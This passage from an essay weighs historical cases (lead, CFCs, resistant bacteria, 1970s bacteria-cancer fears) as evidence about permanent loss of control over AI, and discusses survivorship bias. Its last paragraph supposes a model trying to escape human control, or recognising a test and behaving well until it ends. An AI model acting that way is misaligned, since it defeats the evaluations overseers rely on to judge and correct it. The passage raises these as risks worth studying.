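The four cases are least useful for the danger that worries many AI researchers most, a permanent loss of control over AI. Lead, CFCs and resistant bacteria did their damage gradually, so governments that acted decades late still prevented much of it. Governments could not undo a sudden and permanent disaster by regulating afterwards.

The historical record is also biased, because historians can study only the disasters that people survived, and governments could still correct those. The absence of an unrecoverable disaster in the past is therefore weak evidence about a technology that could cause one. The selection bias in the four cases works in the opposite direction by making warnings look more reliable than they are, and nobody knows which bias has the larger effect.

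An unprecedented harm is not more likely just because history can't rule it out. In 1974, biologists also feared something unprecedented, that gut bacteria could spread cancer, and laboratory experiments settled much of the question. An equivalent experiment for AI would have to show whether a model would try to escape human control if it had the chance. Its results could be less reliable than those from bacteria, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave well until it is over.
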